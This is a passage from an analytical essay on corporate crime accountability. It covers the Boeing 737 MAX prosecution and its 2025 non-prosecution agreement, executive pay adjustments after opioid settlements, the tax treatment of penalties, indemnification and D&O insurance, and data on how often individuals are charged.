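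Prosecutors could clear senior management because they had defined the crime narrowly, as two pilots misleading the FAA group that sets training requirements. Other Boeing staff had told the separate FAA group that judges whether an aircraft is safe to fly that MCAS now worked at low speeds. The charge therefore did not cover the single sensor, the hazard assessment or the decision to make Level B a design goal. In the later plea deal, the U.S. Department of Justice called this charge "the most serious readily provable offense".

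### What happened to the people

In October 2021 a grand jury indicted Forkner on six fraud charges. The judge dismissed two, and Forkner stood trial on four counts of wire fraud against airlines that had bought the MAX. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and said that Boeing's engineers had kept information from him and that his message described a simulator that wasn't working properly. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Boeing, however, remains bound by its admission that Forkner and his colleague, whom prosecutors never charged, intended to defraud the FAA.

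The only executive who paid a penalty paid it over statements to investors. In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with Boeing for $200 million and with Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive from 2015 to 2019, for $1 million. The SEC found that after the Lion Air crash Muilenburg approved a press release describing the aircraft as safe, although a Boeing review had already identified MCAS as a safety issue. Neither Boeing nor Muilenburg admitted or denied the findings.

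Boeing's board had dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019. He received no severance pay and gave up share awards worth about $14.6 million, but left with pension benefits and shares worth about $62 million. The SEC's penalty was less than 2% of that $62 million. Losing his job and the share awards cost him far more than the penalty, and both losses came a year before Boeing's first settlement with prosecutors.

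Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. In September 2021 a Delaware judge allowed them to proceed with their main claim, that the board had failed to oversee aircraft safety. Before the crashes, no board committee had been responsible for it. The parties settled that November for $237.5 million, and insurers paid all of it. The directors admitted no wrongdoing, but Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and an ombudsman for employees doing safety work on the FAA's behalf.

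| Person | Part in the events | Personal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Keith Leverkuhn, general manager of the MAX programme | Approved the extension of MCAS | No charges; moved to another senior post in 2018 and retired in 2020 |
| Michael Teal, chief project engineer | Approved the extension of MCAS | No charges; became chief project engineer of the Boeing 777X in 2017 |
| Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot | Asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual and its training report | Charged with fraud; acquitted in 2022 |
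| Forkner's colleague, a technical pilot | Knew of the extension and did not tell the FAA's training group | No charges |
| Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive | Approved a misleading statement after the first crash, according to the SEC | Lost his job and $14.6 million in share awards; $1 million penalty |
| Directors | Had no committee for aircraft safety | Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement |

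### Did the agreement change the factory?

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The 2021 agreement was due to expire two days later.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug the previous September so that others could repair rivets. They made no record of this, so nobody checked that the bolts were back. In its final report in 2025, the board blamed Boeing for not giving factory staff adequate training, guidance and supervision. Investigators could not establish who had closed the plug, so neither Boeing nor a court could have punished that person.

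Boeing had received many warnings about missing records. Its rules required staff to document every part they removed, so that someone would check it after reinstallation. The U.S. Department of Justice found that Boeing received "numerous reports" of staff breaking this rule during the three years of the agreement. It made three further findings about the factories:

- Boeing's safety assessments between 2021 and 2023 warned that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver unsafe aircraft. Senior executives nevertheless put keeping aircraft moving through the factories ahead of reducing this work.
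- Boeing received hundreds of reports about employees who misused the stamps that certify a job as complete. It responded with training but did not test properly whether the training worked.
- At the 787 factory in South Carolina, false stamps made it appear that staff had completed every required step. The employees involved did not understand the stamping policy.

Boeing did not adopt the department's findings as its own, but they agree with the Safety Board's account of the door plug. Together they are strong evidence that the 2021 agreement had not changed how Boeing ran its factories.

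The agreement coincided with changes elsewhere at Boeing. The company appointed its first global chief compliance officer in 2020, had all its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the business units, and created a permanent board committee on safety. It also introduced rules and training on communicating with regulators. These changes responded directly to the MCAS deception, though several came before the agreement, as BP's reforms came before its plea. They did little about the pressure to deliver aircraft. In June 2018, before either crash, Ed Pierson, a supervisor at Renton, had warned the 737's general manager that schedule pressure was damaging quality. Pierson told Congress that when he said the military would stop production in such a case, the manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization".

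The department argued that the agreement applied to factory records because Boeing relies on them when it certifies to the FAA that each aircraft is safe to fly, so false records can lead to false certificates. This is a fair reading of a promise to prevent fraud throughout the company's operations, though Boeing could reasonably object that an agreement about deceiving regulators was never meant to govern how mechanics refit bolts. Prosecutors applied this reading only after the blowout. Without a monitor, the department had depended largely on what Boeing reported to it.

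The blowout led to faster changes than the agreement had. In January 2024 the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production of the 737, which limited how far managers could trade quality for speed. In March Boeing replaced the head of its airliner division and announced that Dave Calhoun, Muilenburg's successor, would leave by the end of the year. Calhoun had been on the board since 2009, throughout the MAX's development.

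Shareholders sued again, seeking to hold current and former directors and officers responsible for the safety and manufacturing problems that led to the blowout. The Delaware court dismissed the case in August 2026, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, but does not require that the effort succeed. The safety committee Boeing created after the crashes would therefore tend to make a second suit harder to win.

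### From a guilty plea to no prosecution

In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice declared that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, which allowed prosecutors to revive the original charge. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, according to the case history in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. He objected that the deal gave the court too little say over an outside monitor and made diversity a consideration in choosing one.

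After Donald Trump returned to office, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea, as Insurance Journal reported. In May 2025, with a trial due the next month, it signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead.

| What Boeing agreed to pay or spend | 2021 agreement ($ million) | 2025 agreement ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | 243.6 | 243.6 |
| Victims' families | 500.0 | 444.5 |
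| Airlines | 1,770.0 | None |
| Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programmes | None | At least 455.0 |
| Total | 2,513.6 | 1,143.1 |

Boeing spends about 40% of the 2025 settlement total on itself. Its spending since July 2024, ten months before the agreement, counts towards that share.

The agreement also replaced the proposed monitor with a compliance consultant, whom Boeing nominates and the department approves. The consultant checks Boeing's defences against fraud but does not review its engineering or manufacturing decisions, which the FAA still oversees. Boeing can reject the consultant's recommendations if it tells the department why, and the consultant's reports are normally confidential.

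O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure "the necessary accountability" to keep air passengers safe, but that he could not block the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. He had earlier said that Boeing's offence might be considered the deadliest corporate crime in American history.

### What the appeal court did and did not decide

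Some families appealed under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which gives victims the rights to confer with prosecutors and to be treated fairly. O'Connor had ruled in 2022 that the crash victims counted as victims of Boeing's conspiracy, and later that the department had broken the law by not conferring with their families before the 2021 agreement. He found this was a legal error, not bad faith, and ordered no remedy.

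On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled against the families in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because it had stopped binding the department once Boeing broke it. On the 2025 agreement, they found that a video call two weeks before signing had satisfied the families' right to confer, and that prosecutors had not misled them.

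The families also argued that dropping the charge was against the public interest, but the judges said they had no power under the Act to consider this. They therefore did not decide whether the agreement holds Boeing accountable, and O'Connor's criticism remains a judge's opinion with no legal effect. In May the court refused to rehear the case, as Curley reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

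In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, the families' lawyer complains that the Fifth Circuit called their challenge premature in 2023 and later said it came too late. He is right that the families never got a remedy for a violation a court had confirmed.

Boeing made a clearer admission in civil litigation. In August 2026 it accepted full responsibility in open court for the Ethiopian Airlines crash, as Finn reported in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). This admission, too, came from the company and does not identify who made the decisions about the aircraft.

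### Do the 2025 terms do more for safety than a trial?

The Department of Justice argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment. The agreement secured money for the families and spending on safety without that risk. The department said the families of 110 victims either supported settling before trial or did not oppose the deal, while nearly 100 families opposed it (Yamat and Stengle, 2025, *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge*).

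A conviction would not have brought a larger fine either, because the two criminal penalties together come to $487.2 million, twice what Boeing gained and the most the law allows for this charge. The Justice Department also cited "meaningful improvements" in Boeing's compliance programme and closer FAA oversight since January 2024. Boeing said it would honour the agreement and keep working to strengthen safety, quality and compliance.

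The argument about the fine is sound. Forkner's acquittal shows that Boeing could have been acquitted too, but the risk was probably smaller in Boeing's case. Unlike Forkner, who had made no such admission, Boeing had promised in 2021 not to dispute the statement of facts if prosecutors revived the charge, and prosecutors could have used that statement as evidence.

A conviction could also have put Boeing on probation under a judge, with a monitor who did not depend on the company's cooperation. A trial might have revealed more about how Boeing's managers pursued Level B training, although prosecutors would have had little reason to look beyond the two pilots. Neither outcome would have punished Leverkuhn, Teal or anyone else who approved the design. The FAA's limit on production probably matters more for the factories than a trial or the agreement, because it directly affects what managers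 can gain by rushing.

The 2025 agreement contains one term aimed at individuals. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, in mid-2027 at the earliest, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify that its anti-fraud programme meets the required standard. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify that Boeing has disclosed all evidence and allegations of fraud by its staff against government agencies. Anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate commits a federal crime, and the agreement protects no individual from prosecution. The three executives therefore have a personal reason to find out what their staff are doing, but the certificates cover fraud and disclosure, not the safety of a design.

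## Who ends up paying when a company is fined?

A company pays a fine with its shareholders' money, so a decision-maker who owns shares always loses something, but usually not much. An executive with 0.01% of the shares bears $100,000 of a $1 billion penalty, assuming that the company's value falls by the full amount. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Steve Collis, then chief executive of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, got a $2.5 million cash bonus for 2020, when the company took a $6.6 billion charge for an expected opioid settlement. An executive would need to own 0.25% of the shares to lose as much as that bonus from a $1 billion penalty.

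The comparison is more lopsided when she makes the decision, because the penalty is only a possibility. If she puts the chance of detection at one in four, the penalty costs her $25,000 on average. A shortcut that raises a $2.5 million bonus by more than 1% leaves her better off, unless she also fears dismissal or prosecution.

Chief executives often have more money at stake in company shares, as Tony Hayward did at BP, but the engineers and supervisors who made most of the decisions at the Macondo well presumably owned far fewer shares.

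Most of the cost falls on shareholders who had no part in the decision, which Coffee called the "overspill" problem. These shareholders may not have gained from the offence either. Volkswagen's fraud began in 2006 and became public in September 2015. An investor who sold shares that August got a price that still included the profits from cheating, and the buyer took the loss a few weeks later. Someone who bought after the news broke paid a lower price that already allowed for some of the penalties. The argument for charging shareholders anyway is that they receive the profits when a risk pays off, and that victims would otherwise bear the loss.

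### What tax deductions take off the bill

Until 2017, American companies could not deduct fines and similar penalties from their taxable income, but they could ordinarily deduct restitution, which compensates for harm. Courts ruled inconsistently on which payments counted as penalties, according to Sidley's *Final Treasury Regulations Clarify Limitations on Deductibility of Certain Payments to Governments* (2021).

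Only $5.5 billion of BP's $20.8 billion civil settlement in 2015 was a penalty under the Clean Water Act. The consumer campaign group U.S. PIRG said in a statement, *Deepwater Horizon Settlement Comes with $5.35 Billion Tax Windfall*, that the other $15.3 billion was deductible and would save BP about $5.35 billion in tax. That saving is nearly as large as the penalty. The Los Angeles Times' *BP’s $20.8-billion oil spill settlement may give it a huge tax deduction* (2015) reported that the law professor David Uhlmann thought the figure for deductible payments sounded correct.

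The settlement barred BP from deducting the penalty itself. The Justice Department announced that 80% of that money would go to restoration work in the Gulf region, so BP might otherwise have called it restitution and deducted it. BP's $4 billion criminal settlement was not deductible either, but its clean-up costs were. The Tax Adviser cites a 2010 Congressional Research Service estimate that BP could cut its tax bill by $10 billion under the ordinary rules for business expenses and losses.

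As U.S. PIRG objects, BP's tax deduction shifts part of its bill to the public budget, but it weakens deterrence less than it seems to. Suppose a company can either spend $10 million on a safety measure or run a risk of paying compensation that averages $10 million. It can deduct either expense, so at the 35% tax rate of the time, each costs $6.5 million after tax and the deduction doesn't favour the dangerous option. A penalty that the company can't deduct deters more, because every dollar of it costs the company a full dollar.

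According to the Journal of Accountancy, a 2017 tax law generally stopped companies from deducting what they pay to a government, or at a government's direction, over a suspected violation of the law. They can still deduct restitution, remediation and the cost of coming into compliance, but only if the settlement or court order identifies the payment as one of these and the company establishes that it is. The same law cut the corporate tax rate to 21%. At that rate, BP's $15.3 billion deduction would have saved it about $3.2 billion.

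Large deductions have continued since the change. In early 2021 AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and two other drug companies planned to recover about $1 billion each by deducting part of their opioid settlements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drug distributor AmerisourceBergen boosts CEO’s pay despite historic opioid settlement* (2021). Cardinal said federal law permitted its deductions.

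### Bonuses that leave out the fine

A penalty would hurt most executives more through their bonuses than through their shares, because boards usually tie bonuses to profit. But a board can choose which profit figure to use. The opioid charge gave AmerisourceBergen a $3.4 billion loss in 2020, the largest in its history. When the board set executive pay, it left out the charge and used an "adjusted" profit of $1.6 billion.

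Collis's pay package for the year was $14.3 million. Michael Pryce-Jones, an analyst for the Teamsters union, which was campaigning against the package, estimated from public filings that at least $10.2 million of it depended on using a profit figure that left out the charge. An executive with 0.01% of the shares would have borne $660,000 of the charge, about one-fifteenth of that $10.2 million.

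The three directors on the pay committee defended the decision in AmerisourceBergen's *Schedule 14A*, a filing to shareholders before the 2021 annual meeting. They wrote that adjusted figures reflect what managers achieved in the period, and that the company applied its adjustments consistently, even when they lowered pay. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders had earned about 24% over three years, while Cardinal's had lost 21%. The committee also wanted managers to make decisions, including those about the opioid lawsuits, "without being influenced by the implications those decisions could have on their personal compensation".

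This is a reasonable way to treat the decision to settle. An executive who would lose his bonus by settling might keep fighting in court for years at the company's expense. But the same exclusion also protects the people who took the original risk. The theory behind company-level penalties depends on boards passing the cost to staff through their pay, and this board had deliberately prevented that.

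Cardinal argued in its defence that legal charges often relate to earlier years. A new manager should not lose pay for a predecessor's acts, and a formula that always counted legal costs would make it harder to hire someone to clean up a troubled company. But this argument hardly applies to Collis, who had run AmerisourceBergen since 2011. The company's yearly shipments of opioid pills nearly doubled between 2012 and 2014, to 2.7 billion. It has denied wrongdoing and says its shipments stayed below federal quotas. A board could accept Cardinal's argument and still cut the pay of those who were in charge at the time.

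One study cited by the Inquirer found that 97% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index used adjusted figures in some form in 2017, up from 59% in 1996, although many of the adjustments have nothing to do with legal costs. *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?* (2022), by Nicholas Guest, S.P. Kothari and Robert Pozen, found that chief executives tend to earn unusually high pay where adjusted profit is far above the official figure. This correlation may arise simply because some boards are generous about both adjustments and pay.

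The opioid distributors' shareholders did object. In a March 2021 advisory vote, 48% of AmerisourceBergen's votes went against the executive pay package. Excluding the shares of Walgreens, a business partner that owned over a quarter of the company, about 72% were against, according to the Connecticut Office of the Treasurer's *CT State Treasurer Wooden and RI General Treasurer Magaziner Applaud 72%* (2021). BlackRock, the asset manager, said the committee owed shareholders "a robust explanation" for not reducing Collis's payout, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A 2019 proposal to stop the company excluding legal costs from pay targets won less than 12% of the vote. A similar one won about 35% in 2022, as *The Advisors' Blog* reported in *Non-GAAP Adjustments to Executive Pay* (2022).

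Two of its competitors gave in to shareholder pressure over pay. At Cardinal, opposition to the chief executive's pay rose from 7% to 39% in 2020. The next year its board took opioid costs into account and paid him $780,000 of a possible $2.2 million bonus, as Hammerand (2021) reported. McKesson's board planned to take $2.9 million off its chief executive's pay, according to The Washington Post's *McKesson cuts CEO pay after shareholders demand opioid accountability* (2021). Large investors reacted to penalties in these cases, though Coffee doubted they would bother. Their reaction cost the two chief executives more than the penalties' effect on their shareholdings probably would have.

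### When the company pays its employee's penalty

Prosecutors, regulators and investors can also pursue a decision-maker directly, but the company may then pay on that person's behalf, which is called indemnification. The Delaware Code sets out when a company must, may and may not do this.

| What the person owes | Case brought by a government or another outsider | Derivative suit, brought on the company's behalf |
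|---|---|---|
| Legal costs, if a director or officer wins | Company must pay | Company must pay |
| Legal costs in other cases | Company may pay if the person acted in good faith | The same, but a person whom a court finds liable to the company needs the court's permission |
| Settlement or damages | Company may pay if the person acted in good faith | Company may not pay |
| Criminal fine | Company may pay if the person also had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful | Does not arise |

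Good faith here includes a reasonable belief that the conduct was not against the company's interests. Directors who are not parties to the case, independent lawyers or the shareholders decide whether a current director or officer qualifies. The company can also pay a director's or officer's legal costs during the case if they promise to repay the money should they turn out not to qualify. The company is barred from paying settlements in derivative suits because the money from those suits goes to the company, so it would be paying itself.

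Under Delaware's code, a conviction or settlement does not by itself create a presumption that the person acted in bad faith. A Delaware company could therefore decide that an executive convicted of an offence that requires no guilty knowledge had acted in good faith, and reimburse them for the fine. Purdue's three executives pleaded guilty to an offence of this kind in 2007.

Mullin and Snyder (2005) argue in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* that banning companies from covering their employees' fines usually does more harm than good. They model a crime that benefits the company, which has to pay an employee to commit it. The authorities sometimes miss guilty companies and sometimes convict innocent ones. Employees dislike risk more than companies do, so an honest company can cheaply insure them against a wrongful conviction by promising to cover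 their fines.

Suppose an employee has $150,000 and faces a $100,000 fine if her company is convicted. The authorities convict 1% of honest companies and 50% of guilty ones. A company's promise to cover her fine costs an honest company $1,000 on average and a guilty one $50,000. If the law forbids the promise, each company must raise her pay to compensate for the risk. If her satisfaction rises with the square root of her wealth, a common assumption in economics, she will want about $1,260 extra from the honest company and $54,170 extra from the guilty one.

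The ban therefore costs the guilty company an extra $4,170 and the honest one an extra $260. But the government could impose the same $4,170 on the guilty company by allowing the promise and raising the company's own fine by $8,340, since it convicts the guilty company half the time. This would deter the guilty company just as much and cost the honest one only $83 instead of $260.

Mullin and Snyder find one good reason to ban companies from paying their employees' fines. Prosecutors often need an employee's evidence to convict the company, and they can offer to reduce her fine in exchange. The offer is worth nothing to her if the company is going to pay the fine anyway. Mullin and Snyder also show that personal fines are useful in Coffee's deterrence trap, but a ban adds nothing there because the company has no money to pay its staff's fines. They conclude that officials should forbid indemnification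 "only with great caution".

Their argument assumes the government can raise the company's fine whenever it needs more deterrence. In practice, those fines have usually been small relative to the companies' size, so a personal fine that the company can't reimburse may be the only way to add deterrence. The model also fits Volkswagen's fraud, which helped sell cars, better than the Macondo blowout, which BP never stood to gain from.

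### Insurance for directors and officers

Insurance covers most of what indemnification can't. The Delaware Code lets a company insure its staff against any liability they incur in their work, even liability the company isn't allowed to pay for itself. According to a 2002 survey that Mullin and Snyder cite, 98% of American companies with more than 500 shareholders had directors' and officers' insurance.

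A full directors and officers (D&O) insurance policy has three parts. Side A covers directors and officers when the company cannot indemnify them or is not allowed to. Side B reimburses the company when it does indemnify them, and Side C covers claims against the company itself. Some large companies go without Sides B and C and pay those costs themselves, according to Blank Rome's *Del. Passes Legislation Approving Use of Captive Insurance for Non-Indemnifiable D&O Loss*.

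Insurance policies usually exclude fines, deliberate fraud and illegal personal gains, but the fraud exclusion commonly applies only once a court has made a final finding of fraud against the insured person. If the defendants settle without admitting anything, no court makes such a finding, and the insurer pays. The people suing have a reason to accept this, because if they proved fraud at trial they could lose access to the insurance, which is often more than the defendants could pay themselves. Regulators can prevent this. Mullin and Snyder note that the Securities and Exchange Commission has made some defendants promise not to claim their penalties back from an insurer or employer.

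In December 2021 two pension and benefit funds brought a derivative suit against ten current and former directors and officers of AmerisourceBergen, including Collis and all three members of the committee that had defended his pay. The funds alleged that the ten had ignored evidence of illegal opioid sales, costing the company more than $7 billion. A judge dismissed the case, but Delaware's supreme court revived it, and it settled for $111.25 million in 2025.

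The directors paid none of this sum, although Healthcare Dive reported that they had "agreed to pay" it. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025) provides that the money comes "solely" from the company's insurers and that "under no circumstances" will the ten defendants pay any of it. The defendants denied all wrongdoing and kept the right to have the company cover their legal costs. The court gave final approval in November 2025, according to BLB&G, a law firm for the funds. Insurers also paid all of Boeing's derivative settlement over the 737 MAX and almost 95% of what Volkswagen was to recover under its 2021 settlements.

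Since 2022 Delaware has allowed companies to use a captive, an insurance company that they own, to cover claims they may not indemnify, as Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Fully Embraces Captive Insurance as an Option to Protect Directors* (2022) explains. A company can therefore fund a derivative settlement that it may not pay directly, and receive the money back, less the lawyers' fees. But the captive can't cover fraud that a court has finally established. An independent administrator or people with no stake in the case must approve payments to current directors and officers, and shareholders must be told about a proposed payment before the case settles.

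Defenders of these protections argue that able people would otherwise refuse the job. *Indemnification and Advancement Provisions* (Tumas, Walsh and Filliben, 1992) quotes an appeals court's remark that litigation is "an occupational hazard for corporate directors". In 1986, when insurance for directors had become scarce and expensive, the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton told clients in *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification* that a Delaware bill would "go a long way toward solving" the problem. Delaware passed a law that year that lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

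The fear is understandable when ten people face a claim for $7 billion, and it justifies protecting directors from ruin. But they can be protected from ruin and still bear part of the loss. Germany's Stock Corporation Act, for example, requires management board members to bear at least 10% of an insured loss themselves, up to a cap of at least one and a half years' fixed salary.

Insurance could also improve safety if insurers inspected the companies they cover and charged the careless ones more, as fire insurers do with factories. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people across the industry to find out whether directors' and officers' insurers do the same. *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) reported that these insurers did not monitor how companies were run during the life of a policy and did little to control legal costs once a claim arrived. The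 paper suggested that managers bought the cover with company money mainly to protect themselves, so they had little interest in paying for an insurer that would also monitor them.

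## Are the four cases typical?

The four cases are stricter than average in one respect. American prosecutors charged at least one person at each company, whereas most deferred and non-prosecution agreements come without charges against any individual. It is much harder to say whether what happened afterwards was typical, because nobody has a good measure of how often companies reform after a penalty.

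### Why four disasters can't give a failure rate

These companies are well known because something went badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 companies pay large penalties, which cut the chance of another serious offence from 20% to 10%. The penalties would keep about 100 companies from offending again, but about 100 others would still reoffend, and those are the ones that make the news. Anyone who picks four companies from the news to study will therefore find four that the penalties failed to deter.

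Selection can also make penalties look more effective than they are. Authorities tend to punish a company after an unusually bad period, and a better period often follows even if nobody acts. This may explain some of the fall in BP's serious incidents after 2011.

A fair comparison would match all the companies that paid penalties with similar companies that did not, and follow both groups for years. It would need a measure of conduct that does not depend on how closely the authorities look, such as injuries or measured emissions. Otherwise a punished company might seem to get worse only because inspectors were watching it more closely. The comparison would also have to include companies that never offended, because a fine on one company is meant to deter others.

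Researchers rarely have such data. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) note that the United States has no national database of corporate crime and no equivalent of the victim surveys that reveal unreported street crime. Most research on corporate crime consists of case studies, often of sensational events.

### How often anyone faces charges

The best figures on how often individuals are charged come from Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015). He found 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between federal prosecutors and companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors brought related charges against officers or employees at 104 of the companies, or 34%.

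| What happened to the people charged | Number |
|---|---|
| Charged | 414 |
| Pleaded guilty | 266 |
| Convicted at trial | 42 |
| Charges dismissed before trial | 52 |
| Acquitted at trial | 11 |
| Case pending, or defendant a fugitive or not extradited | 40 |

Most of the 414 were middle managers of some kind. Only 67 were presidents, chief executives or chief financial officers, and another 59 were vice-presidents. Of the 308 people convicted, 128 (42%) went to jail, for an average of 40 months. Courts fined 144 people an average of $382,000.

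About 15% of the cases ended in dismissal or acquittal, a rate Garrett calls far higher than usual for federal white-collar prosecutions. Appeals courts also overturned nine of the convictions. So Mark Forkner's acquittal and the failure of the Deepwater Horizon manslaughter charges were less unusual than they might seem.

The study covers only companies that avoided a conviction. It therefore excludes the Purdue, Volkswagen and BP Deepwater Horizon cases, in which the companies pleaded guilty. Prosecutors may charge individuals more often when a company's conduct is bad enough to require a guilty plea.

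### Why these prosecutions are rare and often fail

One might expect a company's settlement to make its employees easier to convict. The company usually promises to hand over documents, share the results of its own investigation and make staff available for interviews. Garrett offers several reasons why this help often isn't enough:

- In a large organisation, many people each know part of what happened, and prosecutors struggle to prove that any one of them had criminal intent.
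- Some offences require no proof of intent, but a person who broke such a rule unknowingly may not deserve prosecution.
- Some defendants are abroad. Prosecutors indicted eight Siemens employees after the company's record bribery settlement, and by 2015 they had not extradited any of them.
- Prosecutors in some fields may have been content with a settlement and an eye-catching fine.

Prosecutors also depend on the company to tell them who did what. Senior managers may control the negotiations and offer up their juniors. *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016) quotes Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, who did not want companies to deliver "the vice president in charge of going to jail".

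Garrett concludes that prosecuting more individuals cannot replace prosecuting companies, because usually only the company can pay adequate fines, compensate the victims and change its own practices. He would instead use corporate cases to help prosecute individuals, for example by letting prosecutors defer charges only against companies that help identify the culprits. He would also give prosecutors more time to bring complex cases.

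His argument about compensation is convincing. His data are weaker evidence about deterrence, because they record how prosecutions ended, not how anyone behaved afterwards. Prosecutors lost more of these cases than usual, but they still convicted about three quarters of the people they charged, so a manager who expected charges would have good reason to fear them.

### Prosecutions since 2024

Federal courts sentenced 80 companies and other organisations in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended that September. This was the lowest number in three decades, according to *Federal Data Shows Steep DOJ Enforcement Drop in Fiscal Year 2024* (Claypool, 2025), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen. The peak was 304, in 2000. Prosecutors also made 17 deferred and non-prosecution agreements in fiscal 2024, but the combined total of 97 was still the lowest in three decades.

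The number of organisations sentenced has since risen from that low to 110 in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. A sentence can come long after the decision to prosecute, so the rise doesn't mean prosecutors became tougher in 2025. Purdue, for example, pleaded guilty in 2020 but was sentenced in fiscal 2026.

Other counts for the same period moved in the opposite direction. Gibson Dunn's tally of guilty pleas, agreements and declinations fell from 104 in 2024 to 74 in 2025. Only 14 of the 74 were deferred or non-prosecution agreements and a handful were declinations, so more than 50 must have been guilty pleas. But Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counted 21 guilty pleas. With a gap that wide, the firms must have included or found different cases.

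The Justice Department's Fraud Section, which handles many of the largest fraud cases, called 2025 a "banner year" for corporate enforcement. Its *Fraud Section Year In Review 2025* lists 15 actions against companies. Three were indictments, the section's first of companies in more than 15 years. Boeing's non-prosecution agreement accounted for about two thirds of the money.

Hinton and Huffman (2026) argue in *Trends in White-Collar Crime 2025* that the section's count overstates its activity. Without the indictments, 12 resolutions remain, slightly fewer than in 2024, and half of them came from the health care and product safety units. If declinations are left out too, the section resolved one foreign bribery case against a company in 2025, compared with an average of five a year over the previous five years. Hinton and Huffman work for a consultancy whose experts testify in such cases,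 but they explain each adjustment. They also caution that case counts measure prosecutors' activity rather than the amount of fraud.

| Who counted | What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Sentencing Commission | Organisations sentenced, by fiscal year | 80 | 110 |
| Gibson Dunn | Public guilty pleas, agreements and declinations | 104 | 74 |
| Department of Justice | The Fraud Section's own corporate actions, including indictments | 13 | 15 |

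Public Citizen has also tried to count cases that the government dropped. It found that the Trump administration cancelled at least 162 enforcement actions against companies in its first year back in office and halted 14 more, according to Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026). Enforcement actions are a broader category than criminal prosecutions. An earlier list in Claypool's report, for example, includes a lawsuit that accused SpaceX of discriminating against refugees in hiring.

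Enforcement in 2026 is still a mix of cases against individuals and companies. In the second quarter, the Justice Department's foreign bribery work focused mainly on individuals, including a former finance director of the waste company Stericycle, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). At the start of the third quarter, the department entered into a deferred prosecution agreement with Scoular, an agricultural supply company.

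### Who the people in these totals are

The Fraud Section charged 265 people in 2025, over 10% more than the year before, and convicted 235. Most of those charged, 194, faced health care charges, and many had no tie to a large company. Some were doctors accused of selling prescriptions. Others allegedly belonged to a criminal organisation, based in Russia and elsewhere, that used stolen identities to bill American health insurers for more than $12 billion. The section charged only five people with foreign bribery offences. So although there were only 15 corporate actions, these numbers do not show that prosecutors now pursue decision-makers far more often than companies.

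Some of the people did run companies that prosecutors also charged. For example, the section indicted the voting machine company Smartmatic alongside two current executives and a former one over alleged bribes in the Philippines. It also convicted the founder of Done Global, an online seller of Adderall prescriptions, and then indicted the company. But Hinton and Huffman found that cases against individuals linked to the section's corporate fraud and bribery cases had fallen markedly since 2019.

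Totals for companies need the same caution. About two thirds of the organisations sentenced in fiscal 2025 had fewer than 50 employees, and only eight had publicly traded shares. The median fine was $500,000. Courts reduced the fine in 23 of the 110 cases because the organisation couldn't pay. Coffee's deterrence trap is therefore a common problem among small offenders, even if it rarely limits fines on very large companies.

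In a business with a dozen employees, the owner often makes the risky decision and also bears the cost of the fine, so a penalty on the company reaches the decision-maker even if no board or bonus scheme passes it on. The gap between the penalty and the decision-maker at BP or Boeing is a problem of large companies, which make up a small part of the official totals.

### Price-fixing is different

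Antitrust prosecutors, who deal with crimes such as price-fixing, charge far more people than companies. According to the Department of Justice's *Corporations & Individuals Charged* (2025), they charged 275 individuals and 91 companies between 2016 and early December 2025. In 2025 alone they charged 29 individuals and 5 companies. By comparison, about 1.4 people were charged for every company in Garrett's sample.

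Garrett names antitrust as an exception to the general neglect of individuals. Individuals are probably easier to prosecute for price-fixing because it requires people at rival businesses to agree, which gives prosecutors identifiable participants and witnesses at more than one company. Approving a weak pressure test or a single sensor does not produce that kind of evidence. The Antitrust Division's leniency programme also covers both individuals and companies. The comparison is rough, since some of the 275 may have worked for small firms or for companies that prosecutors never charged.

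### How many large companies offend again?

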